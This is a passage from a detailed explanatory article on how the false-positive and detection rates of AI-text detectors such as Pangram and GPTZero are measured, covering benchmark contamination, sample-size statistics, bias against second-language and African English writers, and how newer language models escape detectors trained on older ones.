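The cause was the phonetic spelling that many Wikipedia articles give after a name. The public dataset that Pangram used had reformatted these spellings oddly, and only the human-written articles contained them. The network learned to classify articles by this formatting instead of by their prose. Articles in the holdout set came from the same dataset, so this method worked on them too, but it failed on articles that staff had copied from Wikipedia themselves. Testing on another million articles from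 the dataset would only have made the false result look more certain.

A held-out test uses texts that the developer set aside from the training dataset. It shows whether the network has learned more than the individual training texts, but what it learned may be a quirk of the dataset. An out-of-domain test uses sources or types of writing that were absent from training, so a quirk of one dataset is much less likely to help. This test was harder for the five networks in *Detecting the Machine*.

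Testers can also look for such shortcuts directly. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) audits a widely used collection of fake news by changing one thing at a time, such as how the text is cleaned or how the articles are divided between training and testing. If a classifier's score drops sharply when the tester removes a formatting feature, the classifier was relying on that feature.

A hand-collected set of a thousand texts can reveal that a detector relies on a bad shortcut, but it is far too small to measure an error rate of 1 in 10,000. Pangram also keeps "challenge sets" of 10 to 100 difficult texts, including earlier false positives, and blocks the release of any version that flags the Declaration of Independence or famous lines from literature. A user who tests the detector with the Declaration is therefore repeating a test that every new version must pass before release.

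### RAID and the trouble with public benchmarks

In 2024 Liam Dugan and colleagues published RAID, a large public benchmark for AI-text detectors. It made detectors easier to compare by measuring how much AI text each one caught at the same false positive rate. Pangram, a competitor of the detectors in that study, says they caught practically no AI text once the permitted false positive rate fell below 1 percent.

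Current detectors do much better. Kharisma reports that GPTZero has an AUROC of 0.984 on RAID's leaderboard. Pangram isn't on the leaderboard, but in the company's own test on a sample of RAID texts, version 3.1 was 99.44 percent accurate and version 3.3 was 99.26 percent accurate.

By that measure the newer version was slightly worse, yet Pangram released it partly because it was better at catching text from the latest AI models. RAID can't measure that improvement because its AI texts come from older models. For the same reason, *Synthetic Sources?* took only its human texts from RAID and generated its own AI texts with recent models. The accuracy figure for version 3.3 also doesn't show that the number of human texts wrongly flagged as AI fell from roughly seven to one. The number of AI texts it missed rose from about 370 to 500, and these misses account for most of the errors because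 about 80 percent of the sample is AI text.

A public benchmark also loses value because developers can train on it. A detector trained on the test texts and their labels can memorize the answers. Even without training on the texts, developers can get a similar benefit by building ten versions of a detector and releasing the one that scores highest on the benchmark.

Kharisma gives a likely example from another benchmark, DetectRL. On one part of it, Pangram 4 had an F1 score of 96.93, while RoBERTa, a much simpler network, had 99.75. (F1 combines the detection rate with precision, and 100 is perfect.) RoBERTa had been fine-tuned, presumably on DetectRL's own training texts. In the University of Chicago study, a detector built on the same kind of network but trained on GPT-2 output flagged 95 percent of human passages as AI-written. The training data probably explains most of the difference.

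A benchmark's human texts can end up in a detector's training data by accident. Pangram retrains its detector on human texts from the pre-2022 internet that it wrongly flagged as AI-written. Most testers also use public texts from before 2022, because those are easy to get and almost certainly human, so their tests may include some texts that Pangram has already used to correct its detector.

Private texts avoid this problem. The admissions study used essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed, and detector makers are unlikely to have had access to them. GPTZero and Pangram both rarely labeled those essays "AI", so contamination probably isn't the main reason for their low false positive rates.

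### Workado's 98 percent

Workado advertised its AI Content Detector as 98 percent accurate. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising, alleged that the claim was false, misleading or unsupported. Workado was formerly called Content at Scale AI. A detector of that name caught none of 36 ChatGPT documents in the 2023 test by Weber-Wulff and colleagues.

The FTC's dispute with Workado was largely about the type of text. Workado had told customers that it developed the detector using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned only for academic writing, while Workado's customers were mostly checking marketing content. Independent testing found that the detector was 53 percent accurate on general content.

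The press release describes the 53 percent figure as accuracy on "general-purpose content", but the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the official analysis of the settlement, refers to "non-academic AI-generated text". If the test contained only AI text, 53 percent was a detection rate, which doesn't measure how often the detector flagged human writing.

Workado settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The FTC's final order allows the company to make a claim about a detector's effectiveness only if the claim is not misleading and the company has "competent and reliable evidence" for it at the time. According to the official analysis, that evidence must be "sufficient in quantity, quality, and timeliness". Workado must keep the evidence and file compliance reports. The proposed order also required it to post a description of the evidence within a day of making a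 claim.

The order binds only Workado and sets no minimum number of test texts. How many texts are enough depends on the error rate a company wants to claim.

### How many texts are enough?

Suppose a detector makes no mistakes on *n* human texts. Its true false positive rate, *p*, could still be above zero, because the test may just have been lucky. If the texts are independent of one another, the chance of no mistakes is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance is down to 5 percent:

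(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a detector flags none of *n* human texts, we can be 95 percent confident that its true false-positive rate is no higher than 3/*n*. This is often called the rule of three. If the rate were higher, at least 95 percent of such tests would have turned up a mistake. To support a claimed rate of 1 in 10,000, a company needs to test about 30,000 human texts without a false flag. A test of 2,000 is much too small, because a detector that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 texts, ten times the claimed rate, would still make no mistakes about one time in seven.

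If the detector makes mistakes in a test, the 3 becomes about 4.7 for one mistake, 6.3 for two, 7.8 for three and 9.2 for four. The table applies this to several tests of Pangram.

| Test | Human texts | False flags | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 | 0 | 1.5%, or 1 in 67 |
| Epoch AI | 495 | 0 | 0.6%, or 1 in 165 |
| Jabarian and Imas, threshold 0.5 | 1,992 | 0 | 0.15%, or 1 in 660 |
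| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | 20,100 | 2 | 0.03%, or 1 in 3,200 |
| Pangram's test on PERSUADE 2.0 essays | 25,996 | 0 | 0.012%, or 1 in 8,700 |

*Synthetic Sources?* reported a "zero false positive rate". That is true of its 200 texts, but a detector that wrongly flags 1 in 67 could also produce that result. The test by Epoch AI, a research organization, narrows the range of plausible rates somewhat, and the web study narrows it much more. The web study randomly sampled 20,100 pages from 30 web collections, and they weren't trivially easy to classify, since the open detector flagged 1,593 of them.

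Even the web study can't confirm Pangram 4's advertised error rate of 1 in 24,000, though it doesn't contradict it. A detector with that rate would make two or more mistakes in about one in five tests of 20,100 texts. Kharisma calculates that an outside tester would need about 73,000 error-free texts to confirm that rate.

Outside tests are smaller partly because of cost. Pangram 4 costs developers $0.05 per 100 words, according to The Decoder, so checking 30,000 texts of 500 words each would cost $7,500. The web study used a sample and cut each page to 750 words because Pangram charges by the word. Kharisma mentions a group at TU Darmstadt that left Pangram out of a comparison because testing the commercial detectors would have cost more than $1,500.

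The company's own test was large enough, with 41 false flags on a million web texts. The 95 percent confidence interval, with both a lower and an upper limit, runs from about 0.0029 to 0.0056 percent, or from 1 in 34,000 to 1 in 18,000. Kharisma reports Pangram's published interval as 0.0032 to 0.0050 percent, which is narrower than 41 errors would justify and would fit a test of about two million texts. The difference is too small to change the conclusion. The older claim of 1 in 15,000 for Pangram 3.0 is less well supported. If it rests on four false flags among 62,971 essays, the upper limit is about 1 in 6,900.

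The same arithmetic can show whether chance explains the rise in Pangram's rates since 2025. A rate of 0.001 percent on news requires at least 67,000 texts, because one error in a smaller set would round to 0.002 percent or more. One error in 67,000 texts gives an upper limit of 0.007 percent, well below the 2026 rate of 0.03 percent, so chance is a poor explanation for the rise on news. Chance could still explain the rise on academic writing. The 2025 rate of 0.004 percent could come from one error in about 22,000 essays, which gives an upper limit of 0.02 percent, the same as the 2026 rate.

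All these limits account only for chance in which texts were sampled. They don't correct for a test set that contains the wrong type of writing or texts that the detector saw in training.

### What 1,992 passages can test

The University of Chicago study by Jabarian and Imas is the outside test that Pangram cites most prominently. The researchers declared no conflicts of interest. They took 1,992 human passages from six public datasets, all from before 2020, and had GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each write an equal number of passages of similar length and content. Then they ran Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and the open-source RoBERTa detector on all the passages.

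Half of the human passages are excerpts from novels published before 2000, so any overall rate depends heavily on old fiction. The table gives the commercial detectors' false positive rates by type of text. The last column shows the upper limit that the rule of three would give for a detector that made no mistakes on that type.

| Type of text | Passages | Average words | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai | Limit with no mistakes |
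|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel excerpts | 1,000 | 967 | 0% | 0.45% | 0.25% | 0.3% |
| Résumés | 192 | 790 | 0% | 0% | 0.13% | 1.6% |
| News | 300 | 460 | 0.08% | 1.00% | 0.26% | 1% |
| Blogs | 200 | 199 | 0% | 0.50% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Restaurant reviews | 100 | 133 | 0.75% | 1.00% | 2.18% | 3% |
| Amazon reviews | 200 | 80 | 0.50% | 2.38% | 1.70% | 1.5% |

Detectors clearly do worse on short texts, but only the sample of novels is large enough to measure rates below about 1 percent. Pangram's rate of 0.08 percent on news equals a quarter of one passage, presumably because the rates are averages over the four AI models, each with its own threshold.

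Those thresholds also make the rates hard to apply elsewhere. For each type of text, Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold that maximized the detection rate minus the false positive rate, then reported the errors on the same passages. They did this to show each detector at its best, but a real user has no labelled passages for choosing a threshold. Pangram's threshold was 1.0 for novels and 0.002 for restaurant reviews. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, it flagged no human passages of any type, so its false positives on reviews came from thresholds low enough to catch AI reviews with very low scores.

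For passages under 50 words, Pangram's false positive rate reached 1.9 percent on Amazon reviews and 2.5 percent on restaurant reviews, while GPTZero's reached 3.0 and 3.3 percent. Pangram also missed 22 percent of the very short news passages by Claude Opus 4, and GPTZero missed 44 percent. The miss rates reported for these news passages are all multiples of one ninth, which suggests there were only nine passages. Pangram would then have missed two of them, which is compatible with a true miss rate from 3 to 60 percent. Pangram has since stopped scoring texts under 50 words.

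Jabarian and Imas also propose a fairer way to compare detectors, called a policy cap. An institution first decides the highest false positive rate it can tolerate. The tester adjusts each detector's threshold to stay within that cap and compares how much AI text the detectors miss. The table gives the range of miss rates across the four AI models.

| Cap on false positives | Pangram | Originality.ai | GPTZero |
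|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05–0.30% | 0.4–13.7% | 0.2–2.9% |
| 0.5% | 0.10–0.35% | 0.8–23.0% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.95–2.11% | 7.5–51.3% | 100% |

GPTZero's false positive rate hardly changes with the threshold, so the only way to get it below 0.71 percent was to flag nothing, which is why the share of AI passages it missed jumped to 100 percent. Someone who could accept a false positive rate of 0.71 percent would still find GPTZero very useful.

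The caps of 1 and 0.5 percent allow 19 and 9 false flags on this corpus, so the comparison is meaningful. The strictest cap, 0.01 percent, allows 0.2 of a passage, so only a detector with no false flags can meet it. Pangram had one in 1,992 at the threshold used for that row, which is 0.05 percent, or five times the cap. GPTZero met the cap only because it flagged nothing.

The corpus therefore can't test a cap of 0.0001, or 0.01 percent. Even for a detector with no false flags, the upper limit on the false positive rate would be 0.15 percent, 15 times the cap. Jabarian and Imas write that all the detectors "largely comply" with the caps, and Pangram quotes its low miss rate at the strictest cap as evidence of quality. The result shows that Pangram can catch about 98 or 99 percent of AI passages with almost no false flags on this corpus, but it doesn't establish a false positive rate of 1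 in 10,000.

### Several passages by one author

The rule of three assumes independent texts, and passages by the same author are not independent. A detector may repeatedly flag one writer with unusually regular sentences and never flag another. After four passages by the first writer, a fifth adds little information about how often the detector flags people in general.

Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

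effective number of texts = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *m* is the number of passages per author, and *r* is the correlation between a detector's errors on two passages by the same author. The effective sample size is the number of passages if *r* is 0, but only the number of authors if *r* is 1.

Epoch AI's 495 human passages came from 99 authors, an average of five each. If errors on passages by the same author are uncorrelated, the upper limit on the false positive rate after zero errors is 0.6 percent. With a correlation of 0.25, the 495 passages count as about 248 independent ones, and the limit rises to 1.2 percent. With full correlation, they count as 99, and the limit is 3 percent.

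The same question applies to the novels in the University of Chicago study, since Jabarian and Imas give the number of excerpts but not the number of authors. If 100 authors had supplied ten excerpts each, a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the 1,000 excerpts to about 180 independent ones. The upper limit for novels would then be 1.6 percent instead of 0.3 percent. A tester with a fixed budget learns more from 1,000 people who wrote one passage each than from 100 people who wrote ten each.

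## How do testers know that the human texts are human?

If an LLM wrote some of the texts labelled human, testers will count a detector's correct flags on those texts as false positives. To avoid this, nearly every tester uses texts that existed before ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, since these can't have come from ChatGPT or any later model. Old text is also cheap and plentiful, which helps when testers need 30,000 texts to support a claim.

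For newer texts, testers have to write the texts themselves, take an author's word that a text is human-written, or watch people write. It is hard to collect tens of thousands of texts in any of these ways.

### What a date proves

A date is useful only if someone other than the author can check it. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, tested detectors on Kazakh, using a 1 May 2022 copy of Kazakh Wikipedia and web pages archived before ChatGPT's release. Those dates are hard to dispute, but dates in social media complaints are less reliable. In *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (2026), Whitcomb describes a writer who said on X that Pangram had rated her papers from 2016 and earlier as fully AI-generated. Another user traced the text in her screenshot to a 200-word abstract, and Whitcomb suggests that the abstract was newer than she had said.

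Even a reliable date proves only that the text is older than ChatGPT. The web before 2022 already contained machine translations, pages that software had filled in from templates, and some output from earlier LLMs. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* therefore assumes only that AI text was rare in its control pages. Any AI text in a human baseline makes a detector look worse than it is, because correctly flagging that text counts as a false positive.

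Ozaman, a native speaker of Kazakh, also read 52 randomly chosen "human" passages and judged only 33 sound. Twelve were broken or cut off, five read like machine translation, and two were boilerplate or partly Russian. But these defects don't explain the high false positive rates in the study, since one detector also flagged 28 of the 33 sound passages.

### Texts that the detector has already seen

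Because Pangram searches the pre-2022 web for human texts that its detector wrongly flags and trains on them, it may do better on the usual test texts than on unfamiliar writing. The company's own results suggest roughly how large this effect could be. Emi (2024), in *Pangram Text AI Detector now supports Arabic, Japanese, Korean, Hindi, and more*, reports that after the company extended this search to the 20 most common languages online, the false positive rate fell from 3.17 to 0.14 percent on Spanish how-to articles and from 0.22 to 0.01 percent on 1.8 million Spanish texts from a general web collection. Pangram also enlarged the network and made other changes, so the new training texts may explain only part of the improvement. Still, on a kind of writing that the company has never searched, the error rate could be closer to the earlier figures.

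Texts that have never been online offer a better test. For *Scanning for Pangram errors*, a pseudonymous writer who runs a community for romance readers bought 45 old books that had no e-book on Amazon and no copy on the Internet Archive. The writer scanned the pages and ran all 2.9 million words through Pangram, which divided them into 8,029 segments. It labelled three segments AI-assisted and one AI. All four flags were correct, because they came from tables that the text-recognition software, itself an AI model, had generated from blank pages. The scanning process had added AI text to a supposedly human corpus.

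Pangram made no mistakes on the words that were actually in the books. If Pangram recognized old writing only because it had memorized that writing, it should have flagged many of these segments. The test is weaker evidence of a very low error rate, because the segments come from only 45 books. If the 8,029 segments were independent, the 3/*n* rule would give an upper limit of about 0.04 percent. If errors within a book had a correlation of 0.1, the segments would count as about 430 independent ones, and the limit would rise to 0.7 percent.

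Whitcomb ran a similar test on two science fiction novels, about 70,000 words in total, that he wrote years before ChatGPT and never released. Pangram flagged none of the text. Like the results on private essays in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, this suggests that memorization isn't the main reason for Pangram's low false positive rate. Memorization may still help a little, but these tests can't show how much because none of them compares seen and unseen texts of the same kind.

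### Why some detectors flag the Declaration of Independence

Detectors that measure predictability can mistake a familiar human text for AI writing. An LLM's training data contains many copies of the Declaration of Independence, so after "When in the Course of human" the model gives "events" a probability close to 1. If it gave every token in the text a probability of 0.9, the log-perplexity would be about 0.1, far below that of ordinary prose, and the detector would flag the text.

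Pan African Review's *AI Learned from Human Writers. Now Human Writers Are on Trial* reports that in a 2024 test, ZeroGPT (a different product from GPTZero) rated the Declaration of Independence as 97.93 percent AI-generated. This is weak evidence about the risk to a student, because LLMs have memorized the Declaration but not the student's new essay.

Obscure old texts make a better test. For *Is Pangram useful?* (2026), an anonymous tester used English translations of commentaries by Thomas Aquinas, chosen for their rigid structure and predictable wording. Pangram flagged 13 of 271 passages averaging 36 words (4.8 percent), 7 of 235 averaging 66 words (3.0 percent), and 1 of 150 averaging 94 words (0.7 percent). The flagged passages include stock phrases such as "First, he declares his intention", and a short passage contains little other text for a detector to assess.

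Pangram no longer scores texts under 50 words, but the 66-word passages are long enough. The false positive rate on them was about 150 times the 0.02 percent that Whitcomb cites from the Pangram 4 technical report for texts of 50 to 99 words. The Aquinas test took place in March 2026, before Pangram 4 came out, and covered only one author, chosen as a difficult case. Still, someone who writes short, formulaic answers may face a much higher risk than the average rate.

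### Has human writing changed since 2022?

People have now been reading chatbot prose for four years, and some may have picked up its habits. If so, a detector that never flagged human-written essays from 2019 could flag human-written essays from 2026. The Week's *Pangram* (2026) quotes Slate writer Alex Kirshner, who worries that he has "started to internalize" how a chatbot thinks. He now edits his drafts to sound less like AI and runs his work through Pangram before publication. Some writers may therefore be moving towards AI style and others away from it.

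*I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* reports that its author found it easy to write texts himself that Pangram labelled as AI. He was trying to trigger false positives, so his experiment shows that people can write such texts, but not how often they do so by accident.

The available measurements are small or indirect. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* allows that detectors' error rates may have changed after 2022, but it estimates false positives using only older pages. Whitcomb also tested about 10,000 words of his recent unpublished blog posts, and Pangram flagged none of them.

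*Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It* adds a little evidence from a teacher's tests on students' reading responses in a university course. In spring 2026, after the teacher had told the class about the checks, Pangram labelled 3 of 50 responses AI or mixed. If students had written all 50 themselves, the false positive rate would have been 6 percent. A very large increase in the false positive rate since 2022 is therefore unlikely, at least in that class, but a sample of 50 is too small to detect a rise from 0.01 to 1 percent. Knowing about the checks may also have changed how the students wrote.

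To measure the change properly, testers would need many people to write under supervision today, without access to AI. None of the tests above did this.

### Published prose and raw prose

Most human baselines consist of published texts, which editors have often corrected, while teachers check drafts with typos and clumsy sentences. These drafts might be harder for a detector to classify because they may differ from the texts it was trained on. But they might also be easier, since LLMs make few spelling mistakes and errors could help the detector recognize a human writer.

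Pangram seems to handle raw student writing well. In the university course, it rated all 278 sampled responses from before ChatGPT as human, which puts the upper limit on its false positive rate at about 1.1 percent. These responses were on public wiki pages, so Pangram could have trained on some of them. The company also reports no false positives on the student essays in PERSUADE 2.0.

Other detectors can flag the two kinds of writing at very different rates. Ozaman tested five free English-trained detectors on Kazakh news articles and on student essays and reports from educational websites. The table gives the share of each kind that they flagged and their detection rates on text from four AI models.

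| Detector | News flagged | Student writing flagged | AI text caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakespot | 21.3% | 33.3% | 35.2% |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | 11.5% | 22.7% | 19.6% |
| HC3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| TMR | 88.7% | 70.4% | 52.2% |
| Desklib | 56.8% | 79.6% | 68.6% |

Three of the five detectors flagged student writing more often than news, TMR flagged news more often, and HC3 flagged nothing. For detectors like these, the error rate on news is a poor guide to the error rate on essays.

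### Second-language writers

The best-known evidence of unfair false positives is a 2023 study by Weixin Liang, James Zou and colleagues at Stanford. They ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English exam. The detectors flagged over 60 percent of these essays but did much better on essays by native speakers. Many learners use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which makes their writing more predictable, so a detector that relies on perplexity is more likely to flag it.

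The study didn't include Pangram. In *How accurate is Pangram AI Detection on ESL?* (2025), Emi reports that Pangram flagged none of the 91 essays, and Masrour and colleagues report the same for version 3.3. GPTZero, by its own count, flagged one and labelled another six as possible AI. A sample of 91 essays is large enough to reveal a false positive rate near 60 percent, since sampling error is only about ten percentage points either way, but it is far too small to confirm a rate near zero. Even with no errors, the upper limit on the false positive rate is about 3.3 percent, and Emi acknowledges that a set this small can give only a "very coarse estimate".

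The essays have also been public since 2023. Emi says that Pangram keeps them out of its training data, but outsiders can't verify this. Outsiders also can't verify that Pangram didn't train on PERSUADE 2.0, but that corpus is public, so they can rerun the test. Bender's newsletter post shows that Pangram reports zero errors for every subgroup in PERSUADE 2.0, including English learners. The limit of 1 in 8,700 applies only to the whole corpus. If 2,000 of the essays came from English learners, for example, the limit for that group would be 1 in 670.

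Emi's results on larger collections of learners' English are more informative. Pangram flagged none of 3,907 texts in one collection, one of 5,600 in another and seven of 15,423 in a third. Including the 91 TOEFL essays, it wrongly flagged 8 of 25,021 texts, or 0.032 percent. The errors also make it less likely that Pangram had memorized the texts.

Emi writes that 0.032 percent is "not significantly higher" than Pangram's general rate of 0.01 percent, but the difference is statistically significant unless many of the flagged texts came from the same few learners. A detector with a true rate of 0.01 percent would produce about 2.5 false flags in a test of this size, and would have about a 0.4 percent chance of producing eight or more. The difference is small in practice, at about two extra false flags per 10,000 texts.

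A low error rate and equal treatment are separate goals. Emi cites Turnitin's own false positive rates on texts of at least 300 words, which were 1.4 percent for second-language writers and 1.3 percent for native speakers. By these figures, Turnitin treats the two groups almost equally but wrongly flags far more people in both than Pangram does.

Independent research since then has had mixed results. Ozaman cites a 2026 study by Stowe and colleagues that found detectors still penalize non-native English writers, and a Czech replication from the same year that found no systematic bias. The choice of detector and its training data could explain the disagreement. Emi describes a 2024 study that supports this explanation. Researchers at ETS, the organization behind the GRE exam, built simple detectors, tested them on about 2,000 GRE writing samples and found no bias against non-native writers.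 Emi attributes this to the training data, which included enough second-language writing.

Some second-language writers also use machine translation. Pangram 3.3 falsely flagged one of 600 Google-translated academic texts, which isn't enough to show that translation raises the risk. At the 0.02 percent rate for ordinary academic writing, there would still be about an 11 percent chance of at least one false flag in 600 texts.

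Writers in less common languages may face a bigger problem. Ozaman found that Pangram, GPTZero, Copyleaks and Originality.ai don't list Kazakh as a supported language, and that Turnitin returns no report for it. A Kazakh university can still download a free detector, but the worst of the five free ones flagged 81.4 percent of human passages as machine-written and rated human text as more machine-like than machine text.

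Adjusting the five detectors' thresholds didn't help. At a 1 percent false positive rate on Kazakh development texts, none caught more than 1.3 percent of the AI passages. Ozaman then built a detector for Kazakh that flagged 0.9 percent of human passages and caught 85.2 percent of text from the AI models in its training data. Ozaman chose the detector's final settings after seeing test results, so these figures may slightly overstate its accuracy. They still suggest that the free detectors failed mainly because of their training.

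### The dispute over African English

In *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT. ChatGPT Writes Like Me*, Olang' (2025) describes getting a proposal back with a request for "a more human touch" because it sounded like ChatGPT. Olang' agrees that his writing resembles ChatGPT's, since both favour balanced sentences and transitional phrases, but he learned to write that way as a Kenyan who had to study English.

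Timi Olagunju made a broader version of this argument in the *Pan African Review* in August 2026. He was responding to the case of Jerry Falade, a Nigerian novelist whose agents withdrew his first crime novel from sale because they could no longer authenticate how he had developed it. Falade denies using AI. Olagunju writes that schools in former British colonies taught generations of students to value correctness and formal structure, and that a detector may mistake this style for a machine's. He acknowledges that newer detectors may perform differently.

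The argument became much more heated in October, when Vauhini Vara reported in The Atlantic that Pangram rated all of "The Blue Fighter" as AI-generated except for an excerpt from another author's poem. The story had just won the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza the Caine Prize for African Writing. Kundizeza denied using AI. Mutsaka (2026) reports in *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* that some people asked whether such accusations unfairly target Black authors. Bender argued that detectors were giving racism "a veneer of objectivity".

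The blogger Cremieux tested the claim that Pangram mistakes formal African English for AI writing. If it does, it should also flag articles that the *Pan African Review* published before AI writing became common. According to Whitcomb, Pangram flagged none of 150 articles from before 2024. The share it flagged began to rise in 2024 and grew rapidly in 2025 and 2026.

Pangram might have trained on the old articles as examples of human writing. Cremieux asked Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, about this, and he said the company had not trained on the magazine's articles. Outsiders can't check his answer, and a company that collects text from across the web could include a magazine's articles without choosing it as a source. But Pangram's results on the 45 scanned books and Whitcomb's unpublished novels show that it can recognize human writing it wasn't trained on.

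The test is therefore good evidence that a formal African style doesn't usually trigger Pangram. However, zero flags in 150 articles are compatible with a false positive rate of up to 2 percent, and edited opinion articles differ from short stories. The test also didn't measure how other detectors judge this style, or how human readers do, like the one who sent back Olang's proposal. Emi points out that teachers could treat second-language students unfairly even with an unbiased detector, if they check those students' work more often than other students'.

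Whitcomb also mentions that Pangram rated Olagunju's article as 100 percent AI-generated. This rating can't settle the argument, because Olagunju's complaint is that detectors wrongly flag human writing as AI-generated.

The Caine Prize investigated Kundizeza's story by other means. According to the statement in Caine Prize's *Press*, the review included interviews with the author, the judges and the story's first publisher. An independent forensic investigator also examined the metadata of four drafts, which represented up to 27 hours of writing and editing. On 11 November the prize announced that it had found no evidence of generative AI and that the award stood. From 2027 it will require AI declarations for submitted stories and from shortlisted writers.

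Draft histories aren't conclusive, since a person could still type in sentences from a chatbot. But if the review's conclusion is correct, Pangram misclassified nearly every passage of the story. Unrelated random errors could hardly produce that result. It's more likely that something about this writer's style caused the errors, and an average false positive rate can't show which other writers the detector would misclassify for the same reason.

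## Which AI models and which prompts does the figure cover?

A detection rate depends on the AI models and prompts the tester chose, and it may be very different for a newer model or an unusual prompt. In 2026, one version of Pangram missed 6.5 percent of the scientific abstracts rewritten by one model and 79.8 percent of those rewritten by another.

### Detectors trained on older models

Those two figures come from Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, the most detailed study of how new models affect detectors. They took 4,000 abstracts that the journal PNAS published between 2009 and 2018, before ChatGPT, and had 23 LLM versions rewrite each one. OpenAI made 14 of these versions, Alibaba five and Meta four, and they came out between June 2023 and August 2026. Each model first reduced an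 abstract to bullet points, then wrote a new abstract from them. The new abstracts therefore reported the human authors' findings in sentences written by the model.

Nakajima and Mizuno then trained their own detectors, each on about 3,200 human abstracts and one AI rewrite of each abstract. The detectors differed only in which models wrote the rewrites. The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1 percent of human abstracts from outside the training data. The table shows how much AI text each kind of detector caught.

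| AI models in the training data | Share of rewrites caught |
|---|---|
| The version under test | 99.9% (median of 23 versions) |
| That version and all earlier ones from the same company | 99.3% (median of 23 versions) |
| Only earlier versions from the same company | 95.4% (median of 18 versions), but 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer |

The last row covers the day a new model comes out, before anyone has had time to collect its text. Old training data was usually good enough. Detectors caught at least 85.5 percent of the rewrites by 18 of the 20 versions that had a predecessor in the study. For the other two, detection dropped suddenly. For example, detectors trained on Meta's earlier models caught 99.2 percent of the rewrites by Llama 4, but only 3.8 percent of those by Muse-Glimmer, the next Meta model in the study.

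A detector's age is therefore a poor guide to whether it still works. A detector trained only on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6 percent of the rewrites by GPT-5 or any later OpenAI version. One trained only on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 still caught 86 percent of the rewrites by Qwen3.8, which came out almost two years later.

Training a detector on text from newer models can also make it miss text from older ones. Detectors trained on text from any of the three GPT-5.6 versions caught at most 0.2 percent of GPT-4's rewrites. This matters to anyone checking texts written over several years, such as a researcher measuring how AI use has grown since 2023.

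These were small academic detectors, but the experiment made their task easier by training and testing them on the same kind of abstract. The sudden drops also appeared with a simpler detector that only counts words, with two other rewriting prompts, and with thresholds that allowed 0.5 or 5 percent false positives.

### Why GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer were different

Nakajima and Mizuno's best explanation is vocabulary. Each LLM prefers certain words, and a detector that has learned the habits of one model will catch another model with similar habits. To test this, they counted how often each word appeared in each version's rewrites and compared every pair of versions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

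JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

P and Q are the two models' word frequencies, and M is their average. D(P‖M) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far P is from M. It is the sum, over all words, of the word's frequency in P times log₂(frequency in P / frequency in M). The JSD is 0 if the two models use each word with the same frequency and 1 if they have no words in common.

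Suppose two models could use only the words "show" and "reveal", and one used "show" 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. The average is 50 percent for each word, so D(P‖M) is 0.8 × log₂ 1.6 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.4, or about 0.28. The second model's divergence from the average is the same, so the JSD, which is the mean of the two divergences, is also about 0.28.

Across the 253 pairs of versions, the detection rate tended to be lower when the divergence was larger. The rank correlation was −0.85, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orderings. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer were also the two versions whose vocabulary differed most from their closest predecessor's at the same company.

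This doesn't prove that vocabulary caused the failures, since a company that changes a model's word choice probably changes its sentence structure too. The divergence could still be a useful warning sign, because a detector maker can calculate it from a sample of a new model's output within hours of release and check the detector more carefully if it is high.

### Many specialised detectors or one general one

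If a detector works best on the models it was trained on, a journal could train one for each model and flag an abstract if any of them flags it. Nakajima and Mizuno tried this with all 23 versions. The combination caught 98.6 percent of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites and a larger share of every other model's, but it also flagged 11.9 percent of human-written abstracts.

The false flags add up because each detector makes some mistakes that the others don't. If the 23 detectors made their mistakes independently, the share of human abstracts with at least one flag would be 1 − 0.99²³, or about 21 percent. If they all flagged the same abstracts, the share would stay at 1 percent. The measured rate is between these two figures because the mistakes partly overlap.

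The alternative is a single detector trained on text from all the models, which is how most commercial products work. This pooled detector flagged 0.8 percent of human abstracts and, for the median model, missed 2.8 percent of the rewrites. However, it missed 33.8 percent of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, even though its training data included text from that model.

One possible reason is that the pooled detector saw only about 140 rewrites from each model, because it trained on the same total number as the specialised detectors. But when the researchers trained it on all the available rewrites, it still missed 37.9 percent of Muse-Glimmer's.

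Stricter thresholds made the 23-detector combination a much better option. With its false positive rate lowered to the pooled detector's level, it still caught 99.3 percent of the rewrites from the median model, but missed about one in six of Muse-Glimmer's. However, someone has to train, run and adjust a new detector for every new model.

### Pangram 3.3.2 on the same abstracts

Nakajima and Mizuno also tested Pangram 3.3.2 on 5,000 human abstracts and 400 rewrites from each model. It wrongly flagged one human abstract (0.02 percent), though with a sample of this size the true rate could be as high as 0.11 percent. They counted a rewrite as missed only if Pangram labelled it fully human, so "AI-assisted" counted as a catch. Pangram still missed from 6.5 percent of rewrites for GPT-5 to 79.8 percent for Muse-Glimmer.

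Those error rates would give an accuracy of about 97 percent on an even mix of human abstracts and GPT-5 rewrites. The accuracy would be 60 percent with the same detector and human abstracts but with Muse-Glimmer's rewrites instead of GPT-5's.

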